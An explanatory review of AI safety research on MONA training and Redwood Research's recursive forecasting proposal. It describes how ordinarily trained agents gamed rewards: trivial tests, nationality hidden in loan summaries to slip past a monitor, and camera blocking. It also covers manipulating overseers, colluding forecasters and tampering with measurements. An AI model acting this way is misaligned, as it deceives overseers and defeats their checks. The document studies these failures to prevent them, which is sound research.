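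The proof traces the paths from the decision to utility. In the ordinary agent's causal graph, arrows run from $a_i$ to $s_i$, then to $s_{i+1}$ and so on, and each state has an arrow to its own reward. All these rewards count toward utility, so every state lies on a path to it. In the MONA agent's graph, each state still influences the next, but only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count when the agent chooses $a_i$. The action changes later states, and the agent may know exactly how, but these changes don't add to its utility.

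The agent gains by making a bad act look promising to the overseer, since it has a control incentive on the approval $r^A_i$. The proof assumes that approval depends only on the state right after the act. If the overseer waited to see what happened next before giving approval, the causal diagram would have arrows from later states to the approval, and the agent would again have a reason to control those states.

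Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The first step of a hack might earn high approval by accident, and a model might have acquired other aims earlier in its training, since myopic training doesn't necessarily produce myopic cognition. Agents with longer horizons also don't always collect more reward. In a small decision problem the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead receives a reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead receives −91.

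### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short Python problems. In the first step of each episode, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, and a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the model wrote code. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The task stands in for future work so complex that developers need the agent's help to define success.

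The researchers did ten runs with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards, with a separate one for each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also let the reward for the code reinforce the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating blatantly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Later it switched to code that always returned the same constant. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent, which did sort the list, but it did much worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

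The relative sizes of the rewards made cheating attractive. The test score counted for a tenth as much as the code score, so trivial tests would have increased the agent's total reward even if it had lost its whole test score, provided they raised its pass rate by more than ten percentage points. The agent actually lost very little of its test score, because the trivial tests were correct.

If trivial tests score about as well as good ones, why didn't the MONA agent write them too? Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the DeepMind researchers, about this in an interview. Lindner answered that nothing in MONA pushes the agent towards trivial tests, and that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was realistic, since a person who couldn't judge the tests perfectly would still find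 ten identical ones strange. But the researchers didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so it is unclear how much the result depends on that difference in scoring.

Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. They believe this affected which strategies it explored.

### Loan decisions with a hidden signal

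In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore nationality, and another copy of the model penalised any mention of it in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

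In five runs of each method, the MONA agents scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed almost the same. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the wording of their summaries without mentioning it.

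The researchers checked whether this hack really took two steps by giving the summaries to a copy of the model not trained on the task. Early on, the copy did nearly as well as the ordinary agent, so the summary alone accounted for most of the agent's performance. Later the agent did clearly better than the copy, which means it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the summaries.

Surprisingly, the penalty wasn't why the agent hid nationality. In one experiment the researchers accidentally *rewarded* it for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed the information indirectly. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training began.

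Filan wondered why the MONA agent hadn't learned to use accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries, since using them would have raised its score in the second step. MONA removes the agent's incentive to plant such clues, but not its incentive to use any that are already there. Lindner guessed that stronger training might have taught the agent to use them.

### A camera and two boxes

Two steps are too few to test long plans, so the third experiment used a simple simulated world, Camera Dropbox, with up to 50 steps per episode. On a four-by-four grid, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but it can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. The second box's reward equals the penalty for 100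 extra steps, so blocking the camera increases the total reward whenever the agent has time to do it.

Here the researchers could set how many steps ahead the agent optimised. For approval, they used the future value of each state to an agent that does the task as intended. The agent behaved as the designers wanted with a one-step horizon, but learned to block the camera with longer ones. A small neural network showed the same difference, averaged over ten trials. MONA also corrected an agent that began by always blocking the camera, so its effect can't be due only to keeping agents from trying the hack.

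The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The one-step agent failed the task more often, but even with large errors the agent did well without hacking at some longer horizon. Longer horizons were also safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, but in practice developers wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes. Random errors are also a fairly mild test, because they favour the right act about as often as the wrong one. An overseer who consistently favours the wrong acts could be much worse.

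The researchers chose all three environments because they expected ordinary training to cause hacking there. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude, but it didn't, so MONA had nothing to prevent. The experiments show that MONA can stop multi-step hacks, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces them.

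### Approval that depends on results

Basing approval on an act's actual consequences can bring back the hack, even when each step ignores the agent's own later reward. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model received each summary, and the reward for the copy's decision served as approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality to the copy.

*MONA* describes a range of ways to produce approval. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether an act would help her finish the task herself, but this is very restrictive because she has to be able to carry out the whole plan. The researchers expect that it will often be better for her to judge how useful the act would be if the agent continued the task, without seeing what the agent does next. They designed their main experiments to work this way.

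She could also rely on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on future events. But traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn a high reward. Simulating the rest of the task would bring approval even closer to actual results. In the extreme case, the overseer lets the agent finish, observes all the rewards and calculates approval from them, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

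### A learned overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from designers who already knew the right solution. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval calculated from two simple learned models. One estimates the probability that an act belongs to intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

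The first two columns below come from data DeepMind released, not from new training. The third shows Heath's best run with a learned overseer.

| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reward | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaves as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The learned overseer's agent never hacked, but it also failed at the task about 88 per cent of the time. Hacking requires blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes, which takes more skill than pushing in one, and this agent could rarely manage one. It trained for only 1,536 steps, about 1/650 as many as the others. An ordinary agent might not have learned to hack in that many steps either, in which case the absence of hacking would be no evidence that the learned overseer prevents it.

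Heath thinks that with more training, the agent might learn the intended behaviour, or it might find acts that the learned models overrate and start hacking. He also suggests that the learned models may be too weak to teach the agent anything. Most of his results come from single runs. His experiment shows that developers can swap different overseers into the same test, but it doesn't yet show which overseers work.

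### If the approval contains the foresight, what is gained?

Richard Ngo questioned this approach in 2020. A useful approval signal has to reflect the long-run effects of each act, so the overseer must predict those effects before they happen. With ordinary rewards, she only has to recognise a good result. For example, a computer can easily determine who has won a game of Go, but it is extremely hard to rate each move made by a program that plays better than any human. Ngo thought developers would be giving up a great deal for no clear gain in safety.

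He also pointed out that for any approval function $M$, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

In the two-door example, the overseer's total score is 9 for looking and 5 for guessing, and opening the right door after looking scores 10. With no discounting, the formula gives looking a reward of 9 − 10 = −1, which is the penalty for looking. An ordinary agent trained on this reward would learn to look and then open the right door, like the MONA agent.

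Ngo's third argument is about manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and after each paragraph an overseer predicts how the book will turn out. The agent plans a book that contains propaganda for AI. If the overseer predicts the later paragraphs well enough to judge the book, the propaganda in her own prediction may sway her into approving the paragraph that leads to it. Ngo thought that an overseer who can't predict in that much detail probably couldn't supervise demanding work such as designing a rocket either.

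Rohin Shah, who later helped to start the MONA project, accepted that having to predict consequences handicaps the overseer and that myopic training probably won't produce myopic cognition. His main reply was that small errors in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person approving each move wouldn't have approved of the circling. Shah added that somebody has to predict the effects of century-long plans, and that he would rather not leave this to an agent nobody can trust yet.

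In the end they disagreed mostly about whether people can judge acts without estimating their consequences. Shah thought that people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and that methods such as debate between AI systems could make the overseer more capable than the agent. Ngo expected that the overseer of a very capable agent would have to work out the consequences, and that she might as well wait and see them.

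The experiments support Shah on the main point. In the coding and loan tasks, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, and only ordinary training led to hacking. Ngo's equivalent reward exists, but those developers didn't have it. His formula subtracts the best score available at the next step, which cancels whatever an agent would gain by making that step easier. Developers would need the approval function before they could write such a reward.

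Shah suggested that overseers could watch a whole sequence of acts before approving each one. Ngo was right to warn in reply that this would bring manipulation back. The experiment with the frozen loan officer supports this warning, and the DeepMind researchers now advise against basing approval on actual outcomes.

The experiments hardly test Ngo's argument about the difficulty of oversight. In the coding task, approval required only a rough rating of ten short tests, and in Camera Dropbox the designers could calculate the approval values. Heath's learned overseer is closer to the problem Ngo had in mind, but the agent trained with it had too little training for the results to be conclusive.

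In his interview with Filan, Lindner conceded that a manipulative plan like the novelist's could score best under MONA. He doubted that training would find it, because training proceeds by small improvements, and the first steps of such a plan will usually look strange or useless to the overseer. Filan replied that the danger is an overseer who foresees a high reward but not the method that produces it, and so encourages the step that leads there. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve of the step, and one who sees that the reward comes from something bad will disapprove.

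Filan's example was an agent that sets up a company, or writes another program, to pursue a goal. The overseer can tell that the company will probably make a profit, but not how. Lindner agreed that designers have to avoid this but had no general solution. The agent takes a single acceptable step that leaves the rest of the plan to something nobody is checking, as when an LCDT agent builds an unlabelled planner.

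### Strategies the overseer can't follow

An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies if its overseer can't see why they are good. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* concludes that an agent trained this way would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

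Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this was too pessimistic. Lee took the move seriously immediately, and many surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people once they look about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it gets beyond the amateur's level. Lindner liked the idea and expected that myopic training with good approval could go well beyond human level, because people can recognise good moves and research proposals that they would never have thought of. But he didn't claim that MONA could match the best results of ordinary training when the reward is right.

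Producing approval also takes a lot of resources. Lindner thought this would probably outweigh anything saved by the simpler training, although in some experiments MONA agents learned from less data because they found good first steps sooner.

### How long a step should be

MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step. The coding agents sometimes wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The researchers relied on the penalty for long code to discourage this. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to catch than multi-step ones, since the agent has fewer ways to deceive.

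That argument depends on steps being short. If a step is a month of work, an agent can disable a sensor and exploit the gap within one step, and the entire scheme counts as one act under MONA. The overseer would also have to judge the month's work as a whole, which is about as hard as judging many separate steps. But if steps are very short, the overseer has to do almost all the planning. She may know whether a day's work was sensible but not whether one line of code will turn out to be useful.

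*MONA* recommends making each step too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm, with a margin of safety, and small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. Nobody knows how short that is for very capable agents. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. He expects developers to need both theoretical arguments and tests of how well their overseers judge work of different lengths. Better tools for overseers would allow longer steps.

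Designers can also let the agent count real rewards for $M$ steps and add the overseer's approval at the end. The agent plans those $M$ steps itself and relies on the overseer for anything later. In Camera Dropbox, a larger $M$ tended to improve performance but also made hacking more likely.

### Advice for present systems

The DeepMind researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought these systems were too weak, and their uses too low-risk, to justify giving up performance. Developers could still expect to notice and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, so the researchers advised better monitoring first.

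The researchers made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it. They expected MONA to become more important as agents grew more capable, especially if agents could copy themselves or prevent people from correcting them.

The case for that advice is now weaker because developers train agents on the outcomes of much longer tasks, which creates more opportunities for multi-step hacks. However, the researchers' criterion was whether people could still catch and correct those hacks in time, and longer tasks alone don't determine whether they can. By June 2025, Lindner thought it plausible that MONA would improve performance even in the near term, and he most wanted to see it tried on a realistic task.

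The change would be small for chatbots, because developers commonly train them on people's ratings of single responses, which Lindner considers close to MONA already. It would be much bigger for an agent that works for a day and gets its reward at the end. Lindner suggests stopping such an agent after perhaps an hour and rewarding it for a good approach. MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps, and Heath's extension used only the grid environment, so developers can't tell from them how much performance they would lose.

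## Long-range answers from a chain of short forecasts

MONA needs an overseer who can predict where an act will lead, and for slow or complicated projects there may be no such person. Developers could ask a capable model instead, but a myopic model has little reason to predict accurately if it is scored long before anyone can check the prediction.

In April 2026 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal for getting honest long-range forecasts from such a model. Its example is an invented model called Requiem, which predicts events up to a month away better than the best human forecasters. In August 2032 its users ask who will win November's presidential election. Requiem gives a polished and persuasive answer that doesn't match what happens, even on points where its short-range forecasts suggest it should have known better. During training,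 developers could check its forecasts against outcomes only for events within about a month. A reward model graded the longer-range forecasts immediately, so Requiem learned to make those look good.

Requiem could be what Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls a fitness-seeker, a model whose main goal is to do well by the standards of its training, for instance by earning a high reward. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such models could be especially bad at AI safety research because they try to do well only in ways that somebody can check.

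### Scoring each forecast against the next

Recursive forecasting splits the three-month question into three one-month questions. On 7 August, the model predicts its own September forecast. On 7 September, it predicts its October forecast, and on 7 October, it predicts the election result. Each prediction is scored a month later, but only the October one is scored against the election result.

Squared error, also known as the Brier score, is a common way to penalise forecasts. Here is how it would work if the model's forecasts for one candidate were 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80, and she then won:

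| Forecast made on | Forecast | Target | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0.40 | 0.55, the September forecast | 0.0225 |
| 7 September | 0.55 | 0.80, the October forecast | 0.0625 |
| 7 October | 0.80 | 1, because she won | 0.04 |

Scoring the August forecast directly against the result would give a penalty of 0.36 in November, too late to influence a model that minimizes only the coming month's penalty.

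To see why honesty is the best policy, start with the last forecast. If the model thinks in October that the candidate will win with probability $p$, and reports $f$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=(f-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, so the model does best by reporting $p$. In September, the target is the October forecast $X$, which depends on news the model hasn't seen. The expected penalty is

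$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-X)^2\right]=(f-\mathbb{E}[X])^2+\mathrm{Var}(X),$$

so the best report is the average of the possible October forecasts. If October's polls are equally likely to leave the model at 0.80 or 0.30, it should say 0.55. Since those later forecasts will be honest, 0.55 is also the candidate's chance of winning, given what the model knows in September. In August, if the September forecast is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.25, the model should say 0.40, which is again her chance of winning. The argument works for any number of steps.

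Arun makes the same point in terms of mistakes. If the model can predict a mistake in its next forecast, its later self has a reason to avoid that mistake, provided the later self is equally good at detecting it.

A sequence of this kind, in which the expected next value always equals the present one, is called a martingale. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) cites a proof by Nordhaus that forecasts of a single event form a martingale if each is unbiased and uses all the information in the earlier ones. Developers can look for violations with measures such as the one in *Martingale Score* (2025), which tests how well a language model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. But forecasts can pass such a test without being accurate. A model that forecast 0.5 every month would receive no penalty until the last step, when the penalty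 would be 0.25 whoever won.

The score also has to use the next forecast's exact value. *Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes a similar chain for betting markets, where people are reluctant to tie up money for years. Traders would bet each year on the next year's market price. A reader asked about a bet on rolling a six in 2030. If each market paid out according to whether the next one stood above 50 per cent, the intermediate markets would all fall to zero, although the chance of a six is one in six.

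A commenter on *Higher-order forecasts* pointed out that busy markets already work like a chain, because a trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then. A single model can't trade with anyone, so developers have to provide the intermediate rewards.

### A teaching method used to elicit answers

Learning from one's next prediction is a much older idea. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, describes a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If he gives a 50 per cent chance of rain on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

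The steps between successive forecasts add up to the total error. In the election example, they are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20, which sum to the 0.60 by which the August forecast missed. Sutton uses this to prove that one version of the method, applied to a simple linear learner, makes the same total adjustment as comparing every forecast with the outcome. In that version, each new step corrects the latest forecast and all the earlier ones. Recursive forecasting is closer to another version, which corrects only the latest forecast.

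The main difference is that Sutton's methods teach a learner to predict, whereas Arun assumes the model can already predict well and needs a reason to do so. Developers would explain the scoring to the model, along with the argument that honest forecasts score best. Arun hopes this would work fairly well even before any training.

### What has to be true for the chain to work

The last score has to be reliable, because a fault there affects every earlier forecast. Suppose the candidate has a 40 per cent chance of winning, but there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will falsify the record to show a win regardless of the result. The best forecast is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, in both August and October. Splitting the question into more steps does not reduce the error.

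This makes the method a poor way to ask whether AI systems will seize power. The model may expect those systems to control its rewards afterwards, and so give whatever answer they would reward. Arun suggests keeping to questions that will be settled well before any takeover, or asking about early warning signs such as failing safeguards. Measuring just before the takeover wouldn't be enough, because the prospect of rewards soon afterwards could still sway the last forecast.

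Even without a takeover, the measurement may not capture what people want to know. Arun's example is a model that forecasts which method of detecting misaligned AI will work best. If developers score the methods on misaligned models they built for testing, the forecaster has a reason to recommend one that catches those models, even if it would miss a real case.

The model also has to care about its next score and believe that developers will calculate it. If it cares about pleasing the user instead, the chain doesn't help. If it suspects that the exercise is a test and nobody will return in September to calculate the score, it may again write whatever looks good now. Arun thinks this could be a big problem for developers who don't build a record of keeping their promises to AI systems, although scoring only some of the forecasts might work almost as well as scoring all of them.

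Bias can build up along the chain. If the model is biased towards optimism and adds 0.05 to each forecast, its October forecast is 0.05 too high. In September it predicts that inflated forecast and adds another 0.05, and by August the error is 0.15. In a chain of twelve monthly forecasts, the first could be 0.60 too high. Arun expects this steady growth under squared error, and under a logarithmic score the bias would grow exponentially. A lack of skill is less harmful, because it affects the last forecast once and doesn't grow with the number of steps.

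Training should reduce the bias, since each forecast will tend to be higher than the next and will be penalised for it. But each step gives only weak evidence of the bias. In the example, monthly news moves the first forecast up or down by 0.15, so developers would need several dozen questions to detect an average excess of 0.05.

### When a forecast affects its own target

The backward argument assumes that the model can't influence what it is predicting. But it is usually predicting its own next forecast, so self-influence matters again. In September, the expected penalty of 0.0625 comes entirely from uncertainty about October's polls. If the model could get the pollsters to wait until after 7 October, its next forecast would stay at 0.55 and the penalty would fall to zero. Even a model scored only on that one forecast would therefore gain by leaving everyone less well informed.

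A system that only answers questions has few ways to delay a poll. It has many more if it also acts in the world between forecasts, and Arun expects its influence on outcomes to be much harder to deal with in that case. Developers could use the model only for forecasting, but they would lose a lot of useful work if they did so for months.

The successive forecasters could also cooperate. If they all agreed to say 0.5, the August and September forecasts would incur no penalty. But the October forecaster would have to say 0.5 while believing 0.8, which would raise its expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.25. If it cares only about its own score, it will break the agreement, and the September forecaster can foresee this. So the backward argument gives some protection against collusion, as long as the last forecaster gets nothing in return for cooperating. Arun is unsure how serious the risk is, but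 thinks it would be hard to shape events just by answering the same question repeatedly.

Published forecasts can influence other people too. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their rivals will stick to cautious release schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company then speeds up to avoid being left behind, and the prediction comes true largely because the model made it.

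*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate. One of its examples is a bank run that becomes more likely when a newspaper's AI predicts it. To use simpler numbers than the paper's, suppose a published forecast of $r$ makes the probability of a run $0.3+0.5r$. A forecast of 0.6 is then accurate and has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises the probability to 0.8 but has an expected penalty of 0.20. The AI therefore scores best by forecasting that a run is certain, which both overstates the probability of a run and increases it.

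Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues find rules that keep the error arbitrarily small, but these rules make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error.

A more promising approach is to hold the target fixed while adjusting the forecast, then update the target and repeat. Starting from 0.5, the bank forecast would move to 0.55, then 0.575, and settle at 0.6. Temporal-difference training works much like this, since each update moves a forecast towards the next one without accounting for how the forecast might change its target. But recursive forecasting relies mainly on a model that optimises its score, and such a model will take into account any influence it has. The LCDT cut would make it ignore its influence on later forecasts.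 Arun mentions LCDT as a possible remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts, but says that it has problems and would need modification.

Developers could also ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a bank run given how much money depositors withdraw. The forecast may change how much they withdraw without changing that conditional chance. However, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that ordinary scoring rules can fail to elicit correct forecasts even when the conditional chance stays the same.

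### From forecasts to plans

A reader asked what the proposal was for, if myopia is valuable because a myopic system doesn't plan far ahead. The chain combines short-sighted answers into far-sighted predictions, but it doesn't choose or carry out a plan. Someone else has to think of plans, ask the model how each would turn out, pick one and carry it out. If the plan is to build a factory, people can ask for a new forecast after every stage and change course.

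Asking the model to compare plans gives it another way to influence events. Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.7 and plan B with probability 0.1. If people choose A, an honest forecast of the result has an expected penalty of 0.21. If they choose B, the expected penalty is only 0.09, because B will almost certainly fail. The model can therefore improve its expected score by giving A a 5 per cent chance of success. People then choose B, and since nobody tries A, nobody discovers that the forecast was false. A longer chain doesn't remove the problem, because forecasts of a nearly certain failure also tend to change less from month to month. Oesterheld and colleagues review an earlier proposal to encourage honest forecasts by sometimes choosing plans at random, but this would be expensive for a factory.

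People might instead train a second AI system to find plans, using the chain's forecasts as its reward. The forecasts would then supply the foresight that MONA gets from an overseer's approval. Arun warns against this because a system trained to raise the forecast could learn to tamper skilfully with the final measurement. Redwood Research also suggests using chained forecasts as an incentive for fitness-seekers to do more useful work, but advises that long-term measurements provide only a minority of their incentives. Otherwise, outsiders might more easily manipulate the fitness-seekers with promises of later reward, and gaming a long-term measurement could do more damage.

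Redwood Research reports no experiment on recursive forecasting, and nobody else seems to have published one. The closest work is probably *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), which describes an agent that returns to an open question several times. The agent compares its earlier and later forecasts, looks for what it missed, and revises its instructions and tools before anyone knows the answer. This shows that successive forecasts can provide feedback, but doesn't test whether a reward-seeking model would forecast honestly in such a chain. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), agents also forecast the same event repeatedly, but each forecast is scored against the final outcome.

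Developers can train models on events that have already happened. A language model knows little about events after its training data ends, so developers can ask it a question about that period with a three-month horizon and score the answer immediately. *OpenForecaster* uses such events because waiting for future ones would be too slow. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes a related effort to train language models to forecast.

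That would probably have helped Requiem, since it would have earned rewards for accurate three-month forecasts during training. But a model that optimizes only for a high score may still answer carelessly when it can tell that the event lies in the real future and nobody will check in time. A fair test of recursive forecasting would use such a model, with good short forecasts and poor long ones. It would measure whether the chain improves the long forecasts more than training on past events does.
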